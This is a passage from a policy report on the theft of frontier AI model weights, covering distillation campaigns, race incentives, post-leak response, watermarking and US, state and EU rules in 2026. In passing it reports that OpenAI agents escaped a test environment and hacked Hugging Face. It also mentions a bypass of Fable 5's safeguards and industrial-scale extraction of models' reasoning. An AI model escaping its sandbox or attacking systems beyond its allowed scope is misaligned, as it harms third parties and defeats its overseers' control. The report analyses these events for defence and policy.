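Computing power reduces the saving further. AI researchers spend part of their time thinking and programming, which a model can speed up, and part of it waiting for experiments to run on chips, which it mostly can't. The stolen model also takes up chips that would otherwise run experiments. Let w be the share of research time spent waiting for experiments, r the share of the country's research chips that run the stolen model, and a the number of months it takes to get the model working. Then:

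speed-up = 1 / (w / (1 − r) + (1 − w) / m)

months saved = (speed-up − 1) × (t − a)

The table starts from m = 5 and t = 6 and adds one obstacle at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Obstacle added | Overall speed-up | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 24 |
| Half of research time is spent waiting for experiments | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| A fifth of the chips run the stolen model | 1.38 | 2.3 |
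| Getting the model working takes two months | 1.38 | 1.5 |

With all three obstacles in place, a model ten times as good (m = 50) would save only 2.3 months, because the researchers would still be waiting for their experiments. But if they spent only a fifth of their time waiting, the original model would save 5.8 months. The value of a theft therefore depends more on how much time researchers spend waiting than on how capable the model is. A model that found ways to train with fewer chips would also reduce the waiting, which would most help a country short of chips.

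China is short of chips. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, according to *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that covers AI risk. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* describes a smaller gap. It cites a United Nations report that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent.

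Chinese companies partly make up for the shortage by renting chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. A government might not risk putting stolen weights on a foreign company's computers, where the owner or an American agency could find them, and would then have only the chips it had at home.

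A thief who lacked the developer's know-how would get a smaller research speedup (m) from the model. A developer whose researchers work five times as fast with the model has built its tools and code around it, and its staff have learned what to trust it with. The thief would have to work much of this out alone. China has the people to do it, and so the delay might be short: according to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees there.

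The developer would still be using the same model, with more chips than the rival. If the model sped up the developer's research too, the theft might only keep the rival from falling further behind.

### Ro Khanna's letters

On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley congressman and the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked about all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain unlawful access to their weights, and how they defended against such theft. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click by stealing an advanced model's weights, according to Alper's Reuters article *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. He also thought that theft by a hostile non-state group could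 endanger all of humanity.

Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded to Reuters. In December, Anthropic told the Financial Times that protecting its strongest models was a matter of national security and required cooperation between government and industry, as Newsit reported. Anthropic was commenting on the newspaper's story, not answering Khanna. Senator Banks's office (2026) had earlier published letters to nine AI companies with similar questions, including whether they had policies for telling the government about security threats.

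The companies' answers would be useful because a secret theft leaves little public evidence. But the companies could list only the attempts they had noticed, and they are most likely to have missed those by the most skilled attackers.

Khanna's claim about the lead is partly right. Stealing the best American model would immediately give China an equally good one. But the American lead also consists of chips, staff and research methods, which would remain in the United States. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, so stealing a newly released model would give China a capability it could expect to have within the year anyway. Banerjee doubts the value of frontier weights for much the same reason.

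In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the committee on which Khanna sits published a joint report on Chinese models. The committees' chairmen wrote that Americans could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Z.AI (Zhipu) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Five months is only slightly less than six, so the example mostly confirms the usual estimate. It does suggest that open-weight models have quickly improved at writing exploits, which Kimi K3 did very badly in July.

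A lag as short as five months makes a theft less valuable for everyday work, but in that time an intelligence service could use the stolen model to break into networks, then keep that access for years after everyone else had caught up. Stealing an unreleased model would give the service a longer lead.

### What China can get by distillation

Chinese companies can copy some of an American model's abilities without stealing anything from its developer's servers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of having 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Anthropic later said that another Chinese company, Alibaba, had exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, according to 80,000 Hours.

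The NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) took up the accusation on 8 September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies named those four companies along with StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that they had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly hid their location behind middlemen known as "transfer stations", bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

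The agencies describe attempts to extract not only a model's answers but also its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which shows a second model how to solve a problem. They also say Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By mid-2026, Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

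Some details are puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These oddities don't undermine the main accusation, which matches earlier reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, though both companies have a commercial interest in the matter.

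China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation baseless on 9 September, according to a translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, said American companies extensively distill Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited Chinese progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP.

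Most of the Commerce Ministry's reply defends distillation in general rather than addressing what the six companies did. Its charge of double standards has some merit if American companies do the same. But Chinese developers publish their weights for others to build on, while the American companies' terms forbid what the agencies describe. The ministry considers some of those terms unfair, especially those that exclude whole countries.

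Distillation seems to help Chinese companies a good deal. ANI's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities* reports that the agencies think it reduces the need for computing power, electricity and basic research. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the real cost of the distilled data. 80,000 Hours cites researchers who estimate that, judging by computing power alone, Chinese models should be about 13 months behind instead of six and a half. It also cites the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips.

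These figures are consistent. If a sixteenfold difference in computing power is worth 13 months, a fourfold difference is worth about half that. But distillation may not account for all six and a half months. Chinese developers have also found ways to get more out of their chips, and a calculation based on computing power alone leaves out those gains.

Distillation, however, gives only an approximate copy. A company can't distill a model it can't query, and it can't easily learn what the provider's filters block. The provider can also make its output less useful to a suspected copier. Help Net Security lists several of the agencies' suggestions, such as shortening the reasoning it shows, varying the answers, or quietly passing the requests to a weaker model. Someone with the weights would have the exact model and could read all its reasoning.

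Bessent said in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", AP reported. That would be true of a company that only imitated, but one that also did its own research could start from the distilled model and go further if it had the chips.

A thief could also distill the stolen model. The Cipher Brief article describes Chinese companies transferring an unreleased American model's abilities to smaller, cheaper ones. Because these would need fewer chips, they would be easier to run widely than the original, and they might also be easier to share with companies without revealing where they came from.

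### Whether secure weights encourage a race

Better security for model weights might make governments compete harder, because it would raise the stakes of an AI race for both sides. If the loser can soon steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing does less harm.

Let W be the value to a government of being the only one with the most advanced AI, L the value if only its rival has it, and S the value if both do. Let q be the chance that whichever side loses soon steals the winner's weights. Then:

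value of winning = (1 − q) × W + q × S

value of losing = (1 − q) × L + q × S

difference = (1 − q) × (W − L)

If better security reduced q from 60 to 10 per cent (invented figures), the difference between winning and losing would rise from 40 to 90 per cent of W − L. A government that reasoned this way would have more than twice as much reason to race.

The opposing argument is that easy theft leaves a leading country less time for caution. A country six months ahead could test its newest model for three months and still be ahead of its rival. If the rival stole the model on the first day of testing, the lead would be gone, and the rival might skip the tests. Longer testing also gives a thief more time to steal the model before its release.

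People who oppose slowing down AI development often cite how small the United States' lead over China is. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", and that every month therefore counts. If theft could erase that lead, his argument for hurrying would be stronger. But Sacks cited the lead to argue for speed, so having a lead does not guarantee caution.

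The argument that security encourages racing seems weaker in practice. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race" even though a determined state could probably steal the leading companies' weights. Weak security has evidently not removed the incentive to race, though better security might add to it. Protecting the weights would at least leave the leader free to slow down if it chose.

Weak security can calm a race only if governments expect the winner's weights to be stolen. If a theft were secret and unexpected, the leading country would go on racing as before, or spend months on careful testing because it believed it was still ahead.

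## What can be done after a leak

A developer cannot recall leaked weights. It also cannot shut down the systems other people build with them, as *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes. But the developer and its government can still find out what the thief has, try to trace the copy, make it harder to get or run, and protect the people it might harm. Most of these steps help far more if they start within weeks, because free models may match the stolen one within months.

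### Establishing what was taken

The developer's security team first has to find out, ideally within hours, which version of the model the thief copied, whether the thief also got the software that runs it, and whether the thief still has access. *AI Model Theft*, a response template for company security teams, lists early steps such as preserving access records and, if the suspect is an employee, checking every code repository that person could open.

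Investigators may have too many records to read by hand. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff used AI agents to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers and identify the affected passwords and keys. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that they had to use an open-weight model because hosted models refused the requests. A frontier developer could use its own models without the filters. A partner or customer that had lost the developer's weights might have no model that would do the work, so it would help to have a suitable one ready beforehand.

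An investigation can fail if an intruder deletes records or an insider's copying looks like normal work. Early answers may also be wrong, as Fireworks AI's first assurance to its customers was. A developer should therefore start preparing as soon as it has good reason to suspect a theft. A false alarm would cause some embarrassment and overtime, but a month's delay could use up much of the time in which a response would help.

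A developer that has already fine-tuned its own copy of the model to see how dangerous a thief could make it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, will know at once which harms to prepare for. Otherwise, it would have to run those tests after the leak, which could take weeks.

### Telling the authorities and other developers

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that the agency then coordinate emergency containment if appropriate. It defines an incident as anything that weakens a claim in the "national security case" a developer writes before releasing a model. Losing an unreleased model may do the most damage, but a theft during development might fall outside this definition because the developer would not have written the case yet.

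Companies can disclose incidents quickly. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after realising that its models were probably responsible. It published preliminary findings "to help defenders understand what happened", according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports a spokesperson as saying that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public. A developer that was the only one to know its weights had been stolen would have more reason to wait, to avoid alarming customers and investors or alerting the thief.

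Other developers need to know about a theft quickly because the same thief may try the same method on them. *AI Security Priorities* notes that an attack discovered by one company often remains unknown to the others until it happens again. Banks and energy companies have permanent centres for sharing such information. The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes only some of the leading companies. Developers may also hesitate to share details with competitors for fear of antitrust claims or lawsuits.

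### Tracing the copy

Investigators want to know where the copy came from and who has it now. Hidden marks in the weights can help answer the first question. A developer can make tiny changes to the weights, using a different pattern for each copy it stores or shares. If a stolen copy turns up, its pattern shows which of those copies it came from. A January 2026 paper found such forensic watermarks cheap and effective.

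A simplified example shows how a mark can survive fine-tuning. Suppose the developer raises or lowers each of n weights by a tiny amount ε, following a secret pattern. When it finds a suspect copy, it subtracts the original weights and averages the differences, reversing the sign wherever the pattern lowered a weight. The mark adds ε to this average. Fine-tuning has changed each weight too, typically by an amount σ, but if those changes have nothing to do with the pattern, they mostly cancel out and leave about σ/√n. So:

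strength of the signal = ε × √n / σ

With a million marked weights, a mark a hundredth as large as the changes from fine-tuning would give a signal ten times the typical effect of chance. A frontier model has far more than a million weights, so the mark can be very faint.

A thief who expects a mark in the weights can try to remove it. Tse and colleagues say that such marks can be defeated with some effort, though they still make anonymous misuse harder. The developer also needs the suspect weights to check them for a mark. If a company provides only answers from a suspected copy, the developer has to rely on a mark in the model's behaviour, such as a secret phrase.

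A developer that planted no mark could still use the statistical tests that Casper and colleagues describe, which compare two models' weights to determine whether they were trained independently. These tests could expose someone who had fine-tuned the stolen model and posted it under a new name. They would not work on a model distilled from the stolen one, because it has its own weights.

Even a perfect mark shows only which copy was stolen. If that copy was on a server that 40 employees could open, investigators would still have 40 suspects, plus anyone who broke in. To find the thief, they would need network records, informants or intelligence, and the search could take months. According to *AI Security Priorities*, the US government can usually identify a foreign state responsible for a theft but has more trouble producing proof that convinces the public.

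### Slowing the spread

If someone posts the weights, the developer can ask hosting sites to remove them, and a cooperative site can do so within hours. Tse and colleagues consider distribution platforms one of the main remaining points of control over a model that has left its developer. A site can block exact copies automatically by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so altered copies need closer inspection. Casper and colleagues report that sites like Hugging Face already have trouble finding and removing models that break their rules, partly because they host so many.

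Removing a model from a hosting site does not delete private copies or stop file sharing. When Hugging Face took down Llama in 2023, the torrent was already circulating. Newer models can be larger, but even a file the size of Kimi K3's, at 1.56 terabytes, takes only about three and a half hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. If 500 people had a copy and each had a 99 per cent chance of deleting it when asked, the chance that every copy would disappear would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent.

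Takedowns could still keep many people from using the model. Few people can remove a large model's refusals or compress it to run on cheaper machines, so most would need a version someone else had prepared. If the big sites kept removing those versions, casual users would have to look in places where files are harder to find and may contain malware.

Cloud companies could make the model harder to run. Running a model the size of Kimi K3 takes at least eight of the newest chips, which most people would have to rent. Cloud companies could check who each customer is, who is paying and what the machines are for. They would need to do this routinely before any theft, since they could hardly vet thousands of existing customers overnight.

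The check would also flag some honest businesses, because many rent the same machines. Suppose 10,000 customers rent enough hardware, five of them to run the stolen model, and the check flags four of the five but also 1 per cent of the honest customers. The company would then have about 104 customers to investigate. That is a manageable number, but the company may still be unable to tell which four are running the stolen model, because it does not normally look at what customers run. Raising the threshold to 64 chips would spare most small businesses but miss anyone running the model on eight.

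A criminal could get round cloud companies' checks on customers by using a front company, a hijacked account or a less careful provider abroad, and a state could use its own chips. The checks would mostly stop individuals and poorly organised groups. They would also leave records, so police who later linked an attack to a rented machine could find out who paid for it. The cloud company could then switch the machine off within minutes.

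### Protecting the likely victims

Tracing and takedowns affect the copy. Other measures reduce what any copy can do, including ones nobody has found.

Emergency patching would probably help most. The developer can run its own copy of the stolen model on widely used software and report the flaws it finds to the software's makers. The flaws the model finds most often are the ones to fix first, because a thief using the same model is most likely to find them too. If the model finds one flaw in nine runs out of ten and another in one run out of fifty, a thief who made ten attempts would almost certainly find the first but have only an 18 per cent chance of finding the second. The developer's search could turn up flaws within days, though writing and installing the fixes would take longer.

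The developer can also give more defenders access to the stolen model, or to a better one. Once the weights are public, well-equipped attackers have the model's abilities anyway, so the developer has little reason to keep vetted defenders waiting. It still has reason to keep its filters for ordinary customers, because most of them could not run the stolen copy, and without the filters anyone with a few dollars could use the dangerous abilities.

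Vetting defenders before an emergency saves time. OpenAI promised to admit Hugging Face to its Trusted Access programme, which would let it use the newest models for defence, only after Hugging Face had been hacked, according to Lupa.cz's *AI agenti OpenAI "utekli" z testovacího prostředí a hackli službu Hugging Face*. An official response could also make things worse. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the US government suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. If the government used that power after a theft, defenders would lose access to the hosted model, but the thief would still have a copy.

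The developer should switch its hosted service to a different model when it can, so that inputs the thief has tested on the stolen copy are less likely to fool the service.

Governments are well placed to warn likely targets, since they can reach banks, power companies and hospitals within a day and can share secret intelligence. The developer can help companies recognise attacks that use the model by describing its typical behaviour, such as the tools it tends to use and the mistakes it often makes. However, a thief can change this behaviour by fine-tuning the model. People stop paying attention to vague warnings, so a warning should recommend a specific action, such as a bank holding large payments to new accounts for an extra day.

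Screening DNA orders can make biological weapons harder to build. People who want to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually need a company to make the DNA, and the company can compare their order with a list of dangerous sequences. Tse and colleagues mention mandatory screening as one way for a society to become more resilient. Screening works regardless of which model helped the customer. Companies that already screen could tighten their checks within days, but getting the others to start would take much longer. Screening would not stop a state that can make its own DNA, and it does not address chemical weapons.

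### Secret and published theft

The table assumes that the developer has discovered the secret theft.

| Step | After a secret theft | After a published theft |
|---|---|---|
| Establish what was taken | Essential, as only the developer's records show what the thief has | Easier, because the files are public, but the developer still has to find the way in |
| Tell the authorities and other developers | Useful, at first in confidence | Useful, and there is little left to hide |
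| Trace the copy | Possible only if a copy turns up or the thief makes a mistake | Can show where the leak began, but not who has downloaded it |
| Remove it from hosting sites | No use | Slows casual users |
| Check cloud customers | Some use against a gang, almost none against a state | Some use against people who must rent chips |
| Patch software | Very useful | Very useful and more urgent |
| Give defenders a model | Useful, but a sudden change may alert the thief | Very useful |
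| Warn likely targets | Useful for a chosen few | Useful for everyone |
| Screen DNA orders | Little use against a state | Useful against small groups |

After discovering a secret theft, the developer and the government have to decide how openly to respond. A thief who learns of the discovery may hide the copy better, attack sooner or publish the weights, but secrecy leaves potential victims unprepared. Patching partly avoids this problem, because software makers release fixes all the time and do not have to explain how they found each flaw. Broad public warnings could wait a few days while the most important fixes are prepared, though probably not much longer if attacks have already begun.

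### A theft nobody notices

Most of these measures can start only once someone discovers the theft. The exceptions are those already in place for other reasons, such as DNA screening, routine checks on cloud customers and quick software patching. A developer can add to them by assuming that a thief already has its best model and asking which flaws the thief would be exploiting now.

Attacks made with a stolen model might also reveal the theft. When Hugging Face discovered its break-in, it did not know who was responsible, but employees suspected a frontier model because the attack was so sophisticated, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. They were right, and OpenAI could confirm it from its own records. After a secret theft, the developer would find no matching requests in its records, but if the attack looked like the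 work of its model, it would have reason to suspect a stolen copy. This would not be proof, since a distilled model might behave in much the same way.

The later a theft is discovered, the less can be done about it. If discovery takes two years, freely available models will probably have caught up with the stolen one long before, and special measures against it would be largely pointless. It would still be worth searching the networks of the most likely victims for intruders who got in before then.

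### Whether anyone has a plan

No government or AI developer appears to have published a plan specifically for the theft of a frontier model's weights. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* said that existing incident-response frameworks largely do not cover model theft, and that there is no clear way to detect it, trace it or repair the damage.

The leading companies have general procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to investigations of critical safety incidents. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a separate incident response plan for investigation, containment and reporting to outsiders. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic has published a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks.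 These procedures might be a reasonable start, but a copy of the weights on someone else's servers is much harder to contain than an incident on the company's own.

Companies and governments may have more detailed plans that they keep private, since a thief could read a published one. The US government has not said how it would respond to a theft. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that it keep a detailed policy secret and publish a short statement, so that foreign governments would expect consequences but not know exactly which ones. No office is currently responsible for writing either the policy or the statement.

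Some of the preparation can't be secret because it involves too many organisations. Hosting sites need to know beforehand whose removal requests to trust, and software makers need to be ready for hundreds of urgent reports at once. *AI Security Priorities* recommends exercises that simulate a model theft, partly to settle in advance who has the authority to take disruptive steps.

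## Laws and company rules on theft and open release

Nobody can take back leaked weights, so laws and company rules mainly have to prevent leaks. They cover how well a developer must protect its weights and whether it may publish them.

### What the companies have promised

American law punishes people who steal weights. Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. That penalty does little to deter an intelligence officer abroad, and the law doesn't require developers to protect their weights. For years, the only rules on protecting weights were those developers wrote for themselves.

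Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the first policy of its kind, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the British research organisation GovAI. Anthropic describes the original idea as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain threshold, such as being able to help people make dangerous weapons, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The May 2025 version was "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It required the company's best models to be secure against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, but not against states that specifically targeted Anthropic or "sophisticated insiders".

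Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and gave up its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 separates recommendations for the whole industry from what the company will do alone. It relies on a roadmap of safety goals and on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and its protections against them. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has been able to request an outside review of these reports, and it can approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

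In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic admitted gaps in its protections. An if-then policy might have obliged the company to stop after a similar admission, but the new policy requires it to explain the risk and justify continuing. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Outsiders probably learn more about Anthropic's security under the new policy, but they have fewer clear promises to hold the company to.

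OpenAI's Preparedness Framework kept its if-then form when the company revised it in April 2025. A model with High abilities needs adequate safeguards, including security controls, before OpenAI deploys it. A Critical model also needs them during development. GPT-6 Astra reached that level in computer security, so the framework required OpenAI to protect Astra before any customer used it. The framework describes types of security controls but doesn't commit OpenAI to a level on RAND's scale. It also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so some of these terms may have changed.

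### Whether Anthropic kept its promise

A dispute from November 2025 shows how hard it is to check such promises from outside. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the company was probably breaking its own policy. Anthropic keeps its weights on computers owned by cloud companies, so the weights can be no safer than those computers. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and a cloud company could have such a team. The post concluded that Anthropic was unlikely to withstand a cloud company's determined attempt to steal the weights.

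Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied to the post. Much of the argument that followed was about who counts as a sophisticated insider. If the term includes people at a cloud company with deep access to its machines, the policy never committed Anthropic to stopping them. The critic objected that the policy would then not cover hundreds of people with the opportunity and motive to take the weights. Many of them worked outside Anthropic, and few readers of the policy would have thought of them as insiders.

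The point about cloud companies is sound, since someone who controls a machine has many ways to attack what runs on it. The conclusion is weaker because it depends on one reading of an ambiguous promise and on a guess about how well the defences would work. Nobody produced evidence that a cloud company had tried to take the weights. An independent auditor with access to both companies' systems might have resolved the question, but the policy did not provide for one.

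### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the company will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

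The law does not set a minimum level of security. A company that promises little and does it would comply, while one that promises a lot and falls short could pay up to $1 million per violation. A dispute like the one over Anthropic's policy could therefore now end up with the state's attorney general. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. (Anthropic rewrote its policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but that alone is no evidence that the law was the reason.)

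Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's emergency office within 15 days. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Under this definition, a developer that discovered a theft before anyone was hurt would not have to report it, even though a warning would help most at that point.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed covered a theft of weights if it showed an increased risk of serious harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended law closely follows California's but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

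Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking it since August 2026. The fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

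A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet the duty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A company that signs must decide which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and then put suitable measures in place. It must report a serious security breach, including the copying of weights, within five days of learning about it, even if nobody was hurt.

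| | Duty to protect weights | Deadline for reporting a theft | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework that covers security, and follow it | 15 days, if the theft has led to death or injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | 72 hours, for incidents the law covers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code | Ensure adequate security; under the code, choose which attackers to stop | Five days, under the code | In force, with fines since August 2026 |

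"Adequate" could be a strict or a lax standard, depending on how the Commission or a court interprets it. METR (2025) published a sample framework that companies can adapt, based mainly on the European code and partly on SB 53. METR does not believe that the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a company could meet the documentation requirements and still be vulnerable to theft.

The European code's security commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. There is little point in guarding a model worse than one already available to download. But if someone posted a stolen frontier model online, the code, read literally, would exempt every weaker closed model too. The Commission would probably resist that reading, and the security duty in the AI Act itself would remain.

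### Compulsory levels and government help

None of these rules requires a developer to reach a particular level on RAND's scale. In his letters of September 2026, Ro Khanna only asked companies what they were doing. A stricter law could require level 3 for every frontier model immediately and level 4 by a fixed date, and have outside specialists test the security by trying to break in. The tests would matter more than the list of measures, since AI may be making intrusions cheaper than RAND assumed in 2024.

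The main objection is that strict security slows research. Researchers who cannot copy weights to a new machine, or who have to work on a network cut off from the internet, run fewer experiments. Suppose that a developer leads its closest foreign rival by G months and that a theft would wipe out the lead. Better security reduces the yearly chance of theft from p₀ to p₁ but slows research by a share s. For someone who cares only about the lead, the security is worth having over a year if:

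(p₀ − p₁) × G > 12 × s

If a developer has a six-month lead and security slows its work by 10 per cent, it loses 1.2 months of progress a year. The security is worth that loss if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. With a slowdown of 25 per cent, the threshold rises to 50 points. Both slowdown figures are invented, and nobody seems to have published a good measurement. The calculation also assumes that a theft would erase the whole lead, which it might not, and this weakens the case for security. It leaves out the harm that criminals or terrorists could do with the weights, which would strengthen the case.

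A single company has less reason to accept the slowdown than the country does, because it would fall behind its American competitors as well as its foreign ones. A law that applied to all American companies would remove much of that disadvantage. Companies have already accepted some delay. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, and that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Neither delay was meant specifically to protect weights, but both suggest that a few months would not ruin a leading company.

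Money and patience might not be enough to reach Level 5. RAND thought in 2024 that a developer would probably also need help from national security agencies. These agencies could share what they know about foreign hackers, vet staff and test the defences with methods that no private company has. In return, a government would learn a lot about the models and gain influence over a company's research. Foreign customers might not welcome that, since by the summer of 2026 they already had reason to worry about American control.

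### American rules on publication before 2026

For most of the history of open-weight models, American developers could publish model weights without restriction. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to keep it that way for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It recommended that the government monitor open-weight models, judge them by their marginal risk, and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

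In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced export controls that would have required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The rule did not cover published weights. Just Security attributes this partly to the intense backlash against SB 1047, an earlier California bill that developers of open models had fought and the governor had vetoed.

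Export law generally doesn't cover published information, so a company would have needed permission to put its weights on a private server in some countries, but not to publish them online.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, confirmed on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* in June 2026 that the administration was still not enforcing the controls on models. By then, it had used export law in another way.

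### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. According to ChinaTalk, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Trump administration that Thursday about ways to get past the model's safeguards. On Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States.

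Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the government worried that people could use the bypass to find unknown software flaws and write working exploits.

The letter relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that might help foreign military intelligence. According to Mondaq, the department had never before treated access to a model as an export. A customer abroad who types a question receives an answer but no copy of the model.

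The restrictions were soon eased. On 26 June, a second letter let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed with approved American institutions. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, none of this appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

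The directive cut off paying customers, whom Anthropic could monitor and ban, unlike someone who had stolen the weights. It did nothing to make the weights harder to steal. The government may have been right to worry about the bypass, but Anthropic fixed that with safeguards it added before Fable 5 returned, and it could have done so without an export order.

The order also had harmful effects abroad. At a lunch during the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that the United States would hurt its own AI companies if it could "turn off the switch" overnight. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that the episode did damage to trust that will be hard to repair. It notes that the Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so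 that they could control their own fate.

If customers take that advice, the directive will have moved them from a service with safeguards to models without enforceable ones. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this kind of problem as an old one. Officials who control too little let adversaries get useful technology, but controlling too much does damage that is harder to see.

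### The July letter and the Chinese models

The next argument was about open weights. In July, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) recounts an Axios report that the Trump administration was considering a ban on the best Chinese models. On 24 July, a group of technology companies published an open letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

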